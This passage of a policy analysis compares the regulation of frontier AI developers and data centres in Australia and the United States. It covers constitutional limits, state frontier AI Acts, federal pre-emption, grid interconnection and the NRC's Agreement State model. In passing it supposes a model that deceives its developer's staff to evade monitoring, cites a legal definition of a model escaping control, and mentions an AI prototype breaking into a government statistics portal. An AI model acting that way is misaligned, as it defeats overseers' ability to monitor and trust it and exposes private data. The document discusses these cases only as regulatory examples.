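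Penalties would also be more legally secure than under the old company law scheme. The Constitution reserves judicial punishment for courts, so the regulator would have to ask a court to impose a penalty for a proven breach. Because the duty would arise under national law, national officials could bring the case in the Federal Court.

If companies must give security agencies early access to models only as a condition of training in Australia, the requirement won't cover models trained elsewhere. Anna-Maria Arabia, chief executive of the new Australian Council on AI Strategy, reportedly argues that the regulator will be effective only if Australia joins the supply chain for frontier AI, and wants the country to attract training compute. Her argument goes too far for incident reporting and independent assessment, because parliament can require both of companies that do business in Australia.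 She is right about bargaining power, though, because a company can withdraw a product more easily than a data centre.

Australia may have some of that power already. ACS, citing ABC News, reports that state government emails suggested Anthropic hoped to locate up to 5 gigawatts of training capacity in New South Wales. That is about three times the capacity of all Australia's existing data centres. Arabia named copyright licensing as the main obstacle to training in Australia. Copyright is a national power, so the national government can change the law without asking the states.

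### Could the Commonwealth have overridden Queensland?

Bowen maintained before the August meeting that the national government could override states that refused to require new renewable generation. Dan Tehan, the opposition's energy spokesman, asked, "How is Chris Bowen going to nationalise this?" He suggested the government might try to use the corporations power and would face a constitutional challenge. Clayton Utz also thought it unclear whether an override would have been possible.

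The strength of Bowen's position depends on who would have to obey the law. His position is strong if the law requires data centre companies to buy certificates from new renewable generators, as the AEMC recommended. The national parliament has done something similar since 2001 through the renewable energy target, which requires electricity retailers and other large buyers to obtain renewable certificates or pay a charge. The target applies in every state, including Queensland. A comparable duty on data centres could rest on the corporations power, the tax power or both.

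The doubts are stronger if the law also gives orders to generators and grid companies, because the Queensland government owns much of the state's power infrastructure. But state ownership alone does not exempt a business from national law. In the *Tasmanian Dam Case* (1983), the High Court treated Tasmania's publicly owned electricity producer as a trading corporation, and it reached the same conclusion about Queensland Rail in 2015.

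However, the Constitution protects the states as governments, so a national law cannot significantly impair a state's capacity to govern itself. This principle comes from *Melbourne Corporation v Commonwealth* (1947), in which the High Court struck down a national law that restricted private banks' business with states and their agencies. A law that singles out a state for a special burden is at particular risk of being struck down.

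Queensland has used this protection before to defend its electricity industry. In 1985 the national parliament passed an Act that created a special procedure for industrial disputes involving Queensland's electricity authorities. The High Court held that the Act's main provisions were invalid because they singled out those authorities.

A rule covering every public or private generator that supplies a large data centre would therefore have a reasonable chance of surviving a court challenge, but one that singled out Queensland's generators would probably fail. A law telling Queensland's government which power stations to build could also fail, because deciding on public investment is closer to the ordinary work of governing than selling electricity is.

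The Northern Territory has no comparable protection, although its electricity system is also publicly owned. Section 122 of the Constitution gives the national parliament a general power to make laws for the territories, which it used in 1997 to override the Northern Territory's voluntary euthanasia law. Parliament could use the same power to impose the renewable standard there, even on an off-grid site like the proposed Beetaloo precinct. Albanese made the same concession to both governments, but only Queensland had a serious constitutional argument for it.

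The energy dispute could also affect the developer duties. According to So, the government plans to put them in the same legislation as the rules on data centre energy and copyright. If Queensland challenged the energy provisions, companies might argue that the whole Act was in doubt. Courts can usually remove an invalid provision and leave the rest, but the Corporations Act 1989 could not work without the provisions the High Court struck down. The government could reduce this risk by putting the developer duties in a separate Act, with their own definitions and enforcement powers.

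### What site duties still need from the states

A national law can impose duties on a company that owns a data centre, but the company may need a state's help to meet them. The table shows how this would affect the plan's main site duties.

| Site duty | What a national law could do | What would still depend on the state |
|---|---|---|
| New power supply | Make the company pay for it | Planning approval and a grid connection for the new generator |
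| Grid costs and reduced load | Make the company pay and cut demand on request | Connection terms under the electricity template and other state laws |
| Water | Limit the company's use and require reports | Supply and pricing by state or local utilities |
| Land use | Stop the company from operating in unsuitable places | Zoning and planning approval |
| Community engagement | Make the company consult residents | The weight that planners give to their views |

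A national law could therefore stop an unsuitable data centre more easily than it could get a suitable one built. This could make it harder for Albanese to deliver the faster approvals he promised. Clayton Utz describes land use as the newest and least developed part of the standards, and notes the government's concern that very large sites could take land needed for housing. A federal minister could write national criteria for choosing sites, but state and local planners would apply most of the rules on whether a particular building can go ahead.

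Parliament could try to override those rules. National telecommunications law already lets phone companies install some small equipment without state planning approval. A similar exemption for data centres might be valid under the corporations power, but it would contradict the promise in August to "complement, not duplicate" state planning processes, and it would not require a local utility to supply the water.

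Lawyers at Clayton Utz expect governments to enforce many of the energy duties by making compliance a condition of connecting to the grid. This would miss off-grid sites and make a national duty depend on an electricity system that runs under state law. The national Treasurer can also attach conditions to some foreign investments, but a local owner could build the same facility without them. A civil penalty in the national Act would cover both foreign and local owners and continue to apply after the site opened.

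Under section 109 of the Constitution, a valid national law prevails over any inconsistent part of a state law. Two laws can be inconsistent if a company cannot obey both, if the state law takes away a right the national law gives, or if the national parliament intended its law to be the only one on the subject. The promise to complement state processes suggests that the national law will include a clause preserving state laws that can operate alongside it.

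Suppose the national standard requires a 100 MW data centre to be able to cut its demand by 10 MW when the grid is under stress. New South Wales would require a cut of 25%, or 25 MW. The centre's operator can obey both rules by cutting 25 MW, so both could apply if the national Act included a clause preserving state law. But if the national Act gave the operator a right to keep drawing 90 MW, the New South Wales rule would take away part of that right, and the national Act would prevail despite the clause. South Australia has also proposed a data centre Act, and similar questions would arise for each duty in it.

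Section 109 can therefore override state rules that conflict with the national law, but it does not supply a rule where a state has none, such as a planning rule on where large data centres should go. It also does not make state officials enforce the national law.

### Where a referral or template law would help

The national parliament can impose the six developer duties with little help from the states today, because nearly all the companies that train frontier models are corporations. The main gap is bodies outside the corporations power, such as a state health department that trained a large model. Parliament might be able to use other powers to reach them, but giving direct orders to a state department would be risky because the constitution protects the states as governments.

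A narrow referral could fill much of this gap. A state could refer to the national parliament power over the reporting and security of large training runs by bodies that are not corporations, while excluding planning and electricity. The national Act could then apply the same duties to those bodies in that state, and the state could agree that its own departments would comply with these duties. Since the corporations power already covers the main developers, parliament could start the scheme without waiting for a referral.

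Template law suits the site duties better, because state planners and network companies would have to apply them. One state could enact a common definition of a large data centre, with common rules on siting and water, and the other states could apply that text in their planning systems. A developer would then face the same test in Brisbane and Adelaide, while each state's officials decided whether a site passed it. The states can put the connection duties in their existing electricity template, but they would have to agree on a new one for land and water. If a state refused to join, the national law could still impose a minimum standard on companies there, but it could not require the state's planners to consider anything more.

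## United States: state frontier AI laws and federal pre-emption

In the United States, the states have moved ahead of the national government. California's duties for frontier developers have been in force since January 2026, while Australia plans to legislate such duties in 2027. New York and Illinois have passed close copies of California's Act, but Congress has passed no comparable law. Since 2025, President Trump and some members of Congress have tried to displace state AI laws. In 2026 the administration also began to influence the release of new models directly, without a new statute.

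### Three Acts with one set of definitions

California's governor signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) imposes duties on developers at two levels. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ operations. Frontier developers must publish a short transparency report when they release a model, report critical safety incidents to the state, and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk.

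A large frontier developer is one whose revenue, including that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. It must also publish a safety framework and follow it. It must send the state a summary of any catastrophic risks it has assessed from its internal use of its models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. The Act defines a catastrophic risk as a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage. The definition covers only incidents in which a model gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's or user's control.

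New York's legislature wrote a different bill in 2025, the RAISE Act, which applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes before signing it in December, and the final version replaced much of the text with California's (MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the original bill allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, and that the changes cut both maximums by 90%. Hochul signed the amending bill on 27 March 2026 (BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828*). The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) also repeats a claim from California's opening findings, that the state is "leading the world in artificial intelligence innovation and research".

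Illinois enacted SB 315 on 6 July 2026, and law firms have disagreed about what it added. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) describes a common state model taking shape, while *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes an "emerging patchwork". Both descriptions are partly right, because the state laws' definitions match almost word for word but their procedures do not. The laws resemble mirror law, but without an official model.

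| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | More than 10²⁶ operations | Same | Same |
| Revenue threshold for the fuller duties | More than $500 million a year | Same | Same |
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits a year later |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
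| Recipient of reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |
| Registration with the state | None | Every two years, with a share of costs | Every year, with a share of costs |
| Whistleblower protections | Yes | None in the Act | Yes |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Same as New York |
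| Who sues for the penalty | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |

### Where a company must meet three different rules

Suppose a developer's staff learn on a Monday in 2027 that a model has been deceiving them to get around its monitoring, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. The developer has 72 hours to tell the New York office and both Illinois bodies, and 15 days to tell California. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, all three states require the developer to alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. A sensible company will send all three states the same report by Thursday, so the 72-hour deadline may in practice replace California's.

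The audit rule could spread in a similar way. From 2028, a large developer covered by the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* must hire an independent auditor each year and publish the report with permitted redactions. California's attorney general could then read these reports, even though California does not require audits. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required annual audits from 2030, to give the young auditing industry time to grow, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. The Illinois audit checks only whether the company has complied with the Act's framework and transparency rules, so a company could pass by faithfully following a weak framework.

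All three Acts let developers meet state duties by following federal rules, but on different terms. California and New York allow an agency to designate a federal law or guidance document with equivalent incident reporting. A developer that opts to follow the designated text then satisfies the state's reporting duty, although New York still requires a copy of each report. Illinois also requires the federal text to include equivalent audits, but a developer that follows it can satisfy the whole Act. In all three states, a developer that opts in and then breaches the federal standard also breaches state law. A state could therefore make voluntary federal guidance enforceable against developers that opt in.

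The state laws may also diverge, as Australia's safety Acts did. New York's office can add reporting requirements by regulation. California's Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by January 2027, whether to update the definitions. If California's legislature raised its threshold to 10²⁷ operations while New York and Illinois kept theirs, a developer whose only model was trained on 3 × 10²⁶ operations would have duties in those two states but not in California.

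### Enforcement gaps and enforcement so far

The Acts avoid one gap that the invented federation of Alder, Birch and Cedar had. They count all the computing used to train a model, including later fine-tuning, regardless of which state it took place in, so a developer can't escape them by dividing a run among data centres in three states.

These Acts require frontier developers of every size to publish transparency reports and report incidents, but their civil penalties apply only to large developers. A start-up that had raised billions of dollars but had almost no revenue could train a frontier model, hide an incident and face no civil penalty under the Acts.

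The definition of a critical safety incident is also narrow. If someone stole a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system), the developer would not have to report it on that ground alone unless the theft led to death or injury. The OpenAI prototype's break-in to Australia's Medicare statistics portal might not have qualified either. OpenAI would not have had to report the breach merely because the model got into private files, but it would have had to if the model had deceived the company in a way that showed materially greater catastrophic risk.

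None of the three Acts imposes duties on data centre operators or sites. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that companies that only host other developers' models are not frontier developers under New York's Act. The Acts also give inspectors no right to enter a data centre or examine its computing logs. If a developer reported 9 × 10²⁵ operations when it had used twice as many, the state would probably depend on a whistleblower to find out.

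Of the three Acts, only California's is in force so far, and no penalty under it is publicly known. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI denied breaking the law. Outsiders cannot easily judge whether companies are reporting incidents properly, because the reports are exempt from California's public records law. The state must publish anonymised summaries each year from January 2027.

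### How a few states can set a rule for the country

A state with a large market can set a national rule when a company cannot cheaply make a separate product for that state. A developer trains a model once and sells it everywhere, and anyone in the country can read the safety framework on the developer's website. Few companies would keep their models out of New York to avoid its Act, because they would lose so many customers. California has a further advantage because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have their headquarters there.

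The penalties add little to this pressure. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just over the revenue threshold, and a much smaller share for the leading developers. The Acts probably work mainly by making companies state publicly what they will do, so that investors, employees and prosecutors can compare the companies' conduct with their promises.

The Constitution gives Congress power over interstate commerce, and the Supreme Court has long held that this limits state laws even when Congress has passed none of its own. The main purpose of this doctrine, known as the dormant Commerce Clause, is to stop states from favouring their own businesses over those of other states.

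The leading recent case is *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from the offspring of pigs kept in very small pens. Almost all the pork sold in California comes from other states, so the producers argued that the state was in effect regulating farms outside its borders. The Court upheld the dismissal of their case. All nine justices rejected a general rule against state laws that affect business elsewhere, but they disagreed about an older test from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), which six of them retained. Under that test, a law that treats everyone alike is still invalid if it burdens interstate commerce clearly more than its local benefits justify.

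The frontier Acts look fairly safe under *Ross* because they impose the same duties on a developer from Texas as on one from San Francisco. A challenger could still argue that three sets of filings and an annual audit are an excessive burden, but they cost little compared with a frontier training run. An Act that dictated how developers train their models would be at greater risk, especially if another state had incompatible requirements.

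One clause in New York's Act is vulnerable to legal challenge because it exempts academic research at accredited colleges in New York but not elsewhere, which favours local institutions on its face. The exemption matters little while universities lack the compute for frontier training runs, and a court could strike it out without affecting the Act's duties on companies.

Even a valid duty can be hard to enforce against a company in another state. A state's courts can generally hear a claim that arises from a company's business there, which covers every large developer that sells to the public. Courts in other states must normally honour the resulting judgment, unless it imposes a penalty under the first state's penal laws. New York might therefore struggle to collect a fine from a developer with no money or property in the state. Its investigators would need help from Texas courts to demand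 records from a data centre in Texas. A developer in China that posted its model's weights online and had no American office could refuse to pay the fine.

### Attempts to displace state law

Congress could displace the state Acts whenever it agreed on a statute. Under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, a valid federal law overrides state law if it expressly says so, if the two conflict, or if the federal law regulates a field so thoroughly that it leaves the states no room.

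In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that included a ten-year moratorium on enforcing most state AI laws, with no federal safety duties to replace the state ones. The Senate removed the moratorium on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. Supporters then tried to attach a similar measure to the annual defence bill and failed again.

President Trump issued an executive order on 11 December 2025 that told the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also told the Commerce Department to identify state laws it considered onerous and make the states that had them ineligible for some federal broadband money. The order did not deter New York, which enacted the RAISE Act later that month, or Illinois, which followed seven months later. According to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, the RAISE Act was the first major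 state AI law to pass despite the order.

The main court fight has been over a Colorado law on discrimination by AI systems that help make decisions such as who gets a job or a loan. Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?* calls Colorado the test case, but the law did not regulate frontier training. Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block it in April 2026, and the Justice Department joined the case, arguing that the law violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. Colorado's legislature replaced the law in May, before the court had ruled on that argument. No court has struck down any of the three frontier Acts.

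The most detailed proposal in Congress is the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft released on 4 June 2026 by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. It would freeze state laws on AI development for three years and require audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). That headline suggests a broader freeze than the draft contains. GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) also describes the pre-emption as covering laws related to AI development. The three frontier Acts would probably be pre-empted, but a law on how employers use AI in hiring probably would not.

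House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, and unions and consumer groups also opposed it. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Democrats won control of both houses of Congress in the November elections. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state AI laws to survive the change in control but thinks a federal standard has become possible.

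### Why an executive order does not pre-empt state law

The Supremacy Clause gives the Constitution, federal laws and treaties priority over state law. Executive orders, which direct federal officials in using powers they already have, are not on that list. President George W. Bush instructed state courts to give effect to an international court's ruling on foreign prisoners. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that his instruction did not bind the Texas courts, because neither Congress nor a treaty had given him the power to bind them.

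Federal agencies can pre-empt state law with regulations, but only if Congress has given them authority over the subject. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, has relied on this limit to contest each federal pre-emption effort since December 2025. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reported EPIC's position that neither the president nor an agency can erase the state laws. EPIC is right about the president acting alone. Its claim about agencies would be too broad as a general rule, but no existing statute clearly gives an agency power over frontier AI safety.

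The Justice Department's task force therefore has to persuade a court that a state law violates the Constitution or an existing federal statute, and the president's order isn't enough to win. That explains why it relied on equal protection in Colorado. It would probably have to argue that SB 53 burdens interstate commerce or forces companies to speak, and *Ross* makes the commerce argument difficult.

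The broadband condition has similar problems. Congress created the programme to build internet networks, so a state could argue that a condition about AI safety is too unrelated to that purpose. The threat of losing the money may still influence a poor rural state with little interest in regulating frontier developers, even if a court would strike the condition down.

### One national rule or several state rules

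The administration, Obernolte and much of the technology industry argue for a single national rule on the grounds that models cross state borders, that complying with many regimes takes money and time, and that California's voters should not set policy for the whole country. A national regulator could also draw on classified information and specialist staff that no state has. These are good reasons to prefer national duties for developers, since there are only a few frontier developers and each would otherwise answer to several regulators with overlapping jobs.

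State lawmakers, EPIC and many state attorneys general defend the states' role. In May 2025 a bipartisan group of 40 attorneys general urged Congress to reject the moratorium. The defenders' most persuasive argument is that Congress has not supplied an alternative, so displacing the state Acts now would remove most of the duties they impose without replacing them. States can also test ideas such as the Illinois audit before the whole country adopts them. Some developers take a middle position. Anthropic, for example, endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, although it preferred a federal standard.

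The complaint that state AI laws form a patchwork is weaker for frontier developers than for the rest of the AI industry, because frontier developers face three Acts with the same thresholds, and small companies are largely exempt. The complaint would be stronger if ten more states added their own audits or deadlines.

The order in which Congress acts also matters. A statute could create federal duties and fund a regulator, then displace the state Acts only once the regulator was ready. If the state Acts lapsed first, a developer could go years without having to report an incident to anyone.

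### Federal control without a new statute

While Congress debated, the administration issued an executive order in June 2026 calling for a "voluntary framework" under which developers would give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement, but *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) describes what followed as licensing in practice. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

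Export controls are binding because they rest on a statute, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the Commerce Department restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to other countries. The rules can also cover its release to foreign nationals inside the United States. An online AI service may have many such users, and a company that cannot reliably tell them apart from Americans may have to withdraw a model from everyone. Export controls can therefore also restrict domestic releases. But they are a poor substitute for a safety law, because Congress designed them for national security and foreign policy. They include no published test for deciding when a withdrawn model is safe enough to return.

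On 29 September, the administration added the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed with the president. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

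| Federal action | Whom it binds | What can happen to a company that refuses |
|---|---|---|
| June order on access before release | Federal officials; companies only if they agree to take part | No penalty in the order, but officials may turn to other powers |
| Export controls | Any company whose technology the Commerce Department controls | Civil or criminal penalties under export law |
| September accord and December deadlines | No one by statute; the companies that signed have made a public promise | Political pressure and damage to the company's reputation |

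None of these actions binds a state or displaces a state AI law. The accord could gain some legal force from the state Acts. SB 53 requires a large developer to comply with its own published framework. If Anthropic wrote the accord's promise of an outside auditor into its framework and then failed to hire one, California's attorney general could sue for the breach. A company could avoid that risk by leaving the promise out of its framework.

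The June order and the export controls are also hard to assess from outside. As of early November, the administration was refusing to release information about the testing framework, according to The Information (*Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, November 2026). Developers can read what the state Acts require, but they can't easily predict when the Commerce Department will step in. This weakens the administration's argument that federal control would be simpler for business.

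### Who controls the connection to the grid

The federal government and the states have a separate dispute about electricity for data centres. States control retail supply, while the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates wholesale power and interstate transmission. A large data centre straddles this division because it buys its power as a retail customer but may connect directly to the high-voltage transmission network and affect supplies in several states.

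In October 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright asked FERC to consider taking over the connection of loads above 20 megawatts to that network. State regulators saw this as a threat to their authority over retail customers. FERC chose a narrower course on 18 June 2026 (Savalia, 2026, *What data center developers need to know about FERC’s large load directives*). It issued "show cause" orders requiring regional grid operators to defend their rules for large loads or propose better ones. The orders did less than the administration wanted, according to *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules* (Sorg and Paullin, 2026), although the Department of Energy (2026) publicly applauded them.

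FERC had found that the major grid operators' existing rules appeared inadequate for data centres. In *6 takeaways from FERC's data center interconnection decision*, Howland (2026) quoted Commissioner David LaCerte warning, "not as a threat, but as a statement of duty," that FERC would dictate solutions if the operators failed to produce them. The approach resembles a national backstop, except that grid operators, rather than states, get the first chance to write the rules.

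In October FERC rejected most of a plan by PJM, the grid operator for 13 states and Washington, D.C., to curtail large loads that did not bring matching new generation. Under the plan, a 500-megawatt data centre in Virginia that arranged only 300 megawatts of new supply could have faced cuts to the remaining 200 megawatts. *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan* (Howland, 2026) reports that FERC found the curtailment rules intruded on state jurisdiction and appeared discriminatory. The decision protects the states' role but leaves a gap, because no single state can easily manage a shortage caused by data centres in several states.

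Texas has avoided much of this dispute because its main grid is largely outside FERC's jurisdiction. In 2025 its legislature passed a law requiring new loads of 75 megawatts or more to be able to reduce their demand in an emergency. Texas could therefore impose a duty on sites by statute, while PJM's states would have to coordinate among themselves or settle the matter with FERC.

The grid operators answered the June orders in November. PJM proposed to study requests from large loads and new generators together in a one-year review. Other operators focused on flexible demand, rules for customers that bring their own generating capacity, and clearer cost information, according to Howland (2026), in *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*. FERC must now decide whether these proposals fix the problems it identified in June without repeating PJM's intrusion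 into state authority.

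## United States: nuclear safety shared between federal and state regulators

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission and the states are still working out who controls a data centre's connection to the grid. Congress divided responsibility for nuclear safety more clearly in 1959. It kept reactors under federal control and let willing states take over regulating most other radioactive materials, such as the sources hospitals use to treat cancer. Forty-one states now license these materials under agreements with the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). When Congress later tried to make the states responsible for disposing of radioactive waste, the Supreme Court's ruling set the modern limit on what federal law can require of a state government.

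### What a state takes over

Before 1959, states regulated X-ray machines and naturally occurring radioactive material, while the federal government alone regulated the materials listed in the Atomic Energy Act. Section 274 of the Act, in *Title 42* of the U.S. Code, lets the federal regulator give up its authority over some of those materials in a state that agrees to take it on. Most of these are byproducts of reactors and particle accelerators, or uranium and thorium. A state can also take over plutonium and enriched uranium, but only in quantities too small to sustain a chain reaction.

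The NRC keeps authority over reactors, uranium enrichment, and imports and exports, and can still issue orders to protect national security. It also regulates places under exclusive federal jurisdiction, mostly military bases and Native American reservations, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Agreement States*. When Connecticut signed an agreement in September 2025, 104 licences moved to the state, but the two Millstone reactors stayed under NRC regulation (NRC, 2025).

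State inspectors then enforce state law, and state courts can hear the cases. A state that has joined, called an Agreement State, therefore doesn't need national officials or courts to enforce its law. Australia's template company law ran into trouble because it relied on both.

### How a state joins

The governor first sends a letter of intent. The state then submits its statutes, regulations, inspection procedures, staffing plan and a draft agreement, and NRC staff review them. Once the governor has certified the programme and formally asked for an agreement, the NRC publishes the proposal for four consecutive weeks and considers public comments. The NRC must sign the agreement if it finds that the state's programme will adequately protect health and safety and is compatible with the NRC's own programme.

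Indiana joined most recently. Its governor made the formal request on 29 January 2026 (NRC, 2026), and the NRC published the proposed agreement on 15 May (ExchangeMonitor, *Indiana sets out to become an NRC agreement state*, 2026). The agreement took effect on 30 September and covered 213 licences (gHale, *Indiana Gains Oversight of Radioactive Materials*, 2026). The process took eight months from the formal request, not counting the time Indiana spent beforehand writing regulations and hiring staff. Governor Mike Braun presented the agreement as an opportunity for more reliable and affordable power, although it gives the state no authority over power reactors.

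Adoption has been slow. Kentucky became the first Agreement State in 1962, according to the Organization of Agreement States' *NRC & Agreement States*, and nine states have still not joined. This does not create an enforcement gap, because the NRC continues to license users in those states. The NRC's *Results of the Annual Count of Active Radioactive Material Licenses* (2026) lists 16,740 licences in March, of which states had issued 14,916. Indiana's transfer brought the states' share to about 90%.

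States can also take over part of the work. In the March count, Wyoming had issued 14 licences and the NRC had 70 in the state.

### Grading which rules must match

Section 274 requires state programmes to be "compatible" with the federal one, though they need not be identical. The NRC sorts its rules by how closely states must follow them, as a policy statement in the Federal Register (2017) explains. The last column of the table suggests how Congress might sort compute rules in the same way.

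| Category | Nuclear rules it covers | What a state must do | Possible compute rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Basic radiation dose limits, key definitions, signs and labels | Adopt an essentially identical rule | How to count the operations in a training run |
| B | Matters that cross state lines, such as transport and the registration of sealed radioactive sources | Adopt an essentially identical rule | Customer records that regulators can match across states |
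| C | Other rules that prevent conflicts or gaps between states | Meet the same essential objective; stricter rules are usually allowed | Physical security of data centres |
| D | Rules that other states do not need to share | Nothing | Application forms |
| Health and safety | Rules that matter for safety within the state | Meet the same essential objective | Emergency shutdown procedures |
| NRC | Powers that cannot pass to a state | Leave them to the federal regulator | Licensing of the largest sites |

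A state can be stricter under category C, but it cannot ban a practice that federal law authorises and that is in the national interest unless it has an adequate safety or environmental reason related to radiation. This protects companies from states that want to use their licensing power to shut out an industry.

The grading addresses a weakness in Australia's model safety Acts, where any parliament could change any clause and nobody had decided which differences mattered. Amendments can still be slow, because states have three years to adopt a new NRC rule required for compatibility. At the rate Epoch AI measured, the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre would grow about 35-fold in that time. Cassel (2026) reported in *Indiana will oversee some radioactive materials under new federal agreement* that the NRC was rewriting its radiation safety rules when Indiana signed,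 so the state may soon have to revise its new regulations.

### What the reviews found

A team of NRC staff and regulators from other states reviews each state's programme about every four years. It checks staffing, inspections, licensing decisions, incident response, and whether the state's regulations are up to date. The NRC's own licensing programme goes through the same process, and state regulators were due to co-lead a review of it in June 2026.

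The NRC's *Annual Report on the National Materials Program Performance for Fiscal Year 2024* (2025) found that 36 of 40 programmes, including its own, adequately protected health and safety. The other four, in Arkansas, Mississippi, New York and Washington, were adequate but needed improvement. Washington lost so many staff that it fell behind on inspections and licences, and it had not fully implemented its incident-handling procedures.

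The report also found 36 of the 39 state programmes compatible with federal rules. The exceptions were Florida, New York and North Carolina, which together held about a fifth of all state-issued licences in March 2026, so the programme was less uniform than the count of states implies. The most common problem was that states adopted rules late. Florida's regulations were unsatisfactory, although its staffing, inspections and licensing were satisfactory.

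When a state's programme falls short, the NRC can hold regular calls with the state, require an improvement plan, or put the programme on probation and announce this publicly. It can also suspend or end an agreement after offering the state a hearing. In an emergency, it can step in without offering a hearing if the state has failed to deal with the danger. Milder measures have sometimes worked. The NRC put Mississippi on probation after a 2022 review and lifted the probation the next year because the programme had improved.

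States can also return regulatory responsibilities to the NRC. New York's governor asked in May 2023 for the state to stop evaluating sealed sources and devices, and the NRC approved the request in August. Idaho returned its whole programme in 1991.

Taking over a large state's programme would be much harder. California had 1,563 licences in March, so reclaiming them would roughly double the NRC's caseload. The NRC might also lack the records it needed. In an earlier report, *Audit of NRC's Agreement State Program*, the agency's inspector general recommended working out what information the NRC would need if a state could no longer run its programme. The power to take back authority is a weak threat unless the national regulator has the staff and records to use it.

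State regulators worry about capacity. At the NRC's *Meeting with the Organization of Agreement States* (2026), held in June, the organisation's chair, Sarah Sanderlin, listed shortages of staff, training, expertise and money. Some state employees work for other states' programmes as contractors in their off hours. Section 274 lets the NRC train state officials but contributes to the problem by not allowing federal funding to run their programmes.

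Federal regulators are not always more careful or expert than state ones. In 2007 investigators from GAO, the auditing arm of Congress, set up fictitious companies and obtained a licence from the NRC. They altered it and used it to arrange purchases of devices that together contained a dangerous quantity of radioactive material. The NRC and the states have since retrained their staff to examine applicants more closely. Sanderlin told the NRC that the states were currently the experts on fusion machines. Washington and Massachusetts had already licensed commercial fusion companies to build test facilities, while the NRC was still consulting on its fusion rules.

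### New York v. United States and the rule against commandeering

Radioactive waste caused a much more serious conflict. By 1979 only three commercial sites for low-level waste were still open, in Nevada, South Carolina and Washington. Low-level waste includes contaminated clothing, medical fluids and equipment from hospitals, laboratories and power plants. The three states no longer wanted to take other states' waste. South Carolina halved the amount it would accept, and the governors of Nevada and Washington announced plans to close their sites.

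Congress passed an Act in 1980 that made each state responsible for disposing of its own low-level waste and encouraged groups of states to build shared sites. It included no penalties, and by 1985 no new site had opened. A second Act, based on a compromise that the governors had negotiated, therefore gave states three incentives:

- The host states could charge extra for outside waste, rising to $40 per cubic foot by 1990. A quarter of the money went into a fund for states that met deadlines for arranging disposal.
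- Host states could charge still more to states that missed the deadlines, and eventually refuse their waste.
- A state that had not arranged disposal by 1996 would have to take ownership of its generators' waste if they asked, and pay for any damage they suffered if it failed to collect the waste promptly.

New York chose to build its own site and identified five possible locations. Residents of the two counties involved objected, and the state and both counties sued the federal government.

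In *New York v. United States* (1992), the US Supreme Court upheld the first two incentives but struck down the third. Congress could not order New York to regulate waste or to take ownership of private companies' waste. Letting the state choose between two unconstitutional orders did not make either valid. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, writing for the majority, argued that such orders also weaken accountability, because voters may blame state officials for a decision that Congress made.

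Justice Byron White objected in dissent that the states had asked for this law, and that New York had helped to negotiate the compromise and had already benefited from it. His complaint about New York's conduct is reasonable, but the majority held that state officials cannot consent to a breach of the Constitution's division of power, because that division exists to protect individuals rather than states. If Congress ordered all states to inspect data centres, governors' support would not make the order valid.

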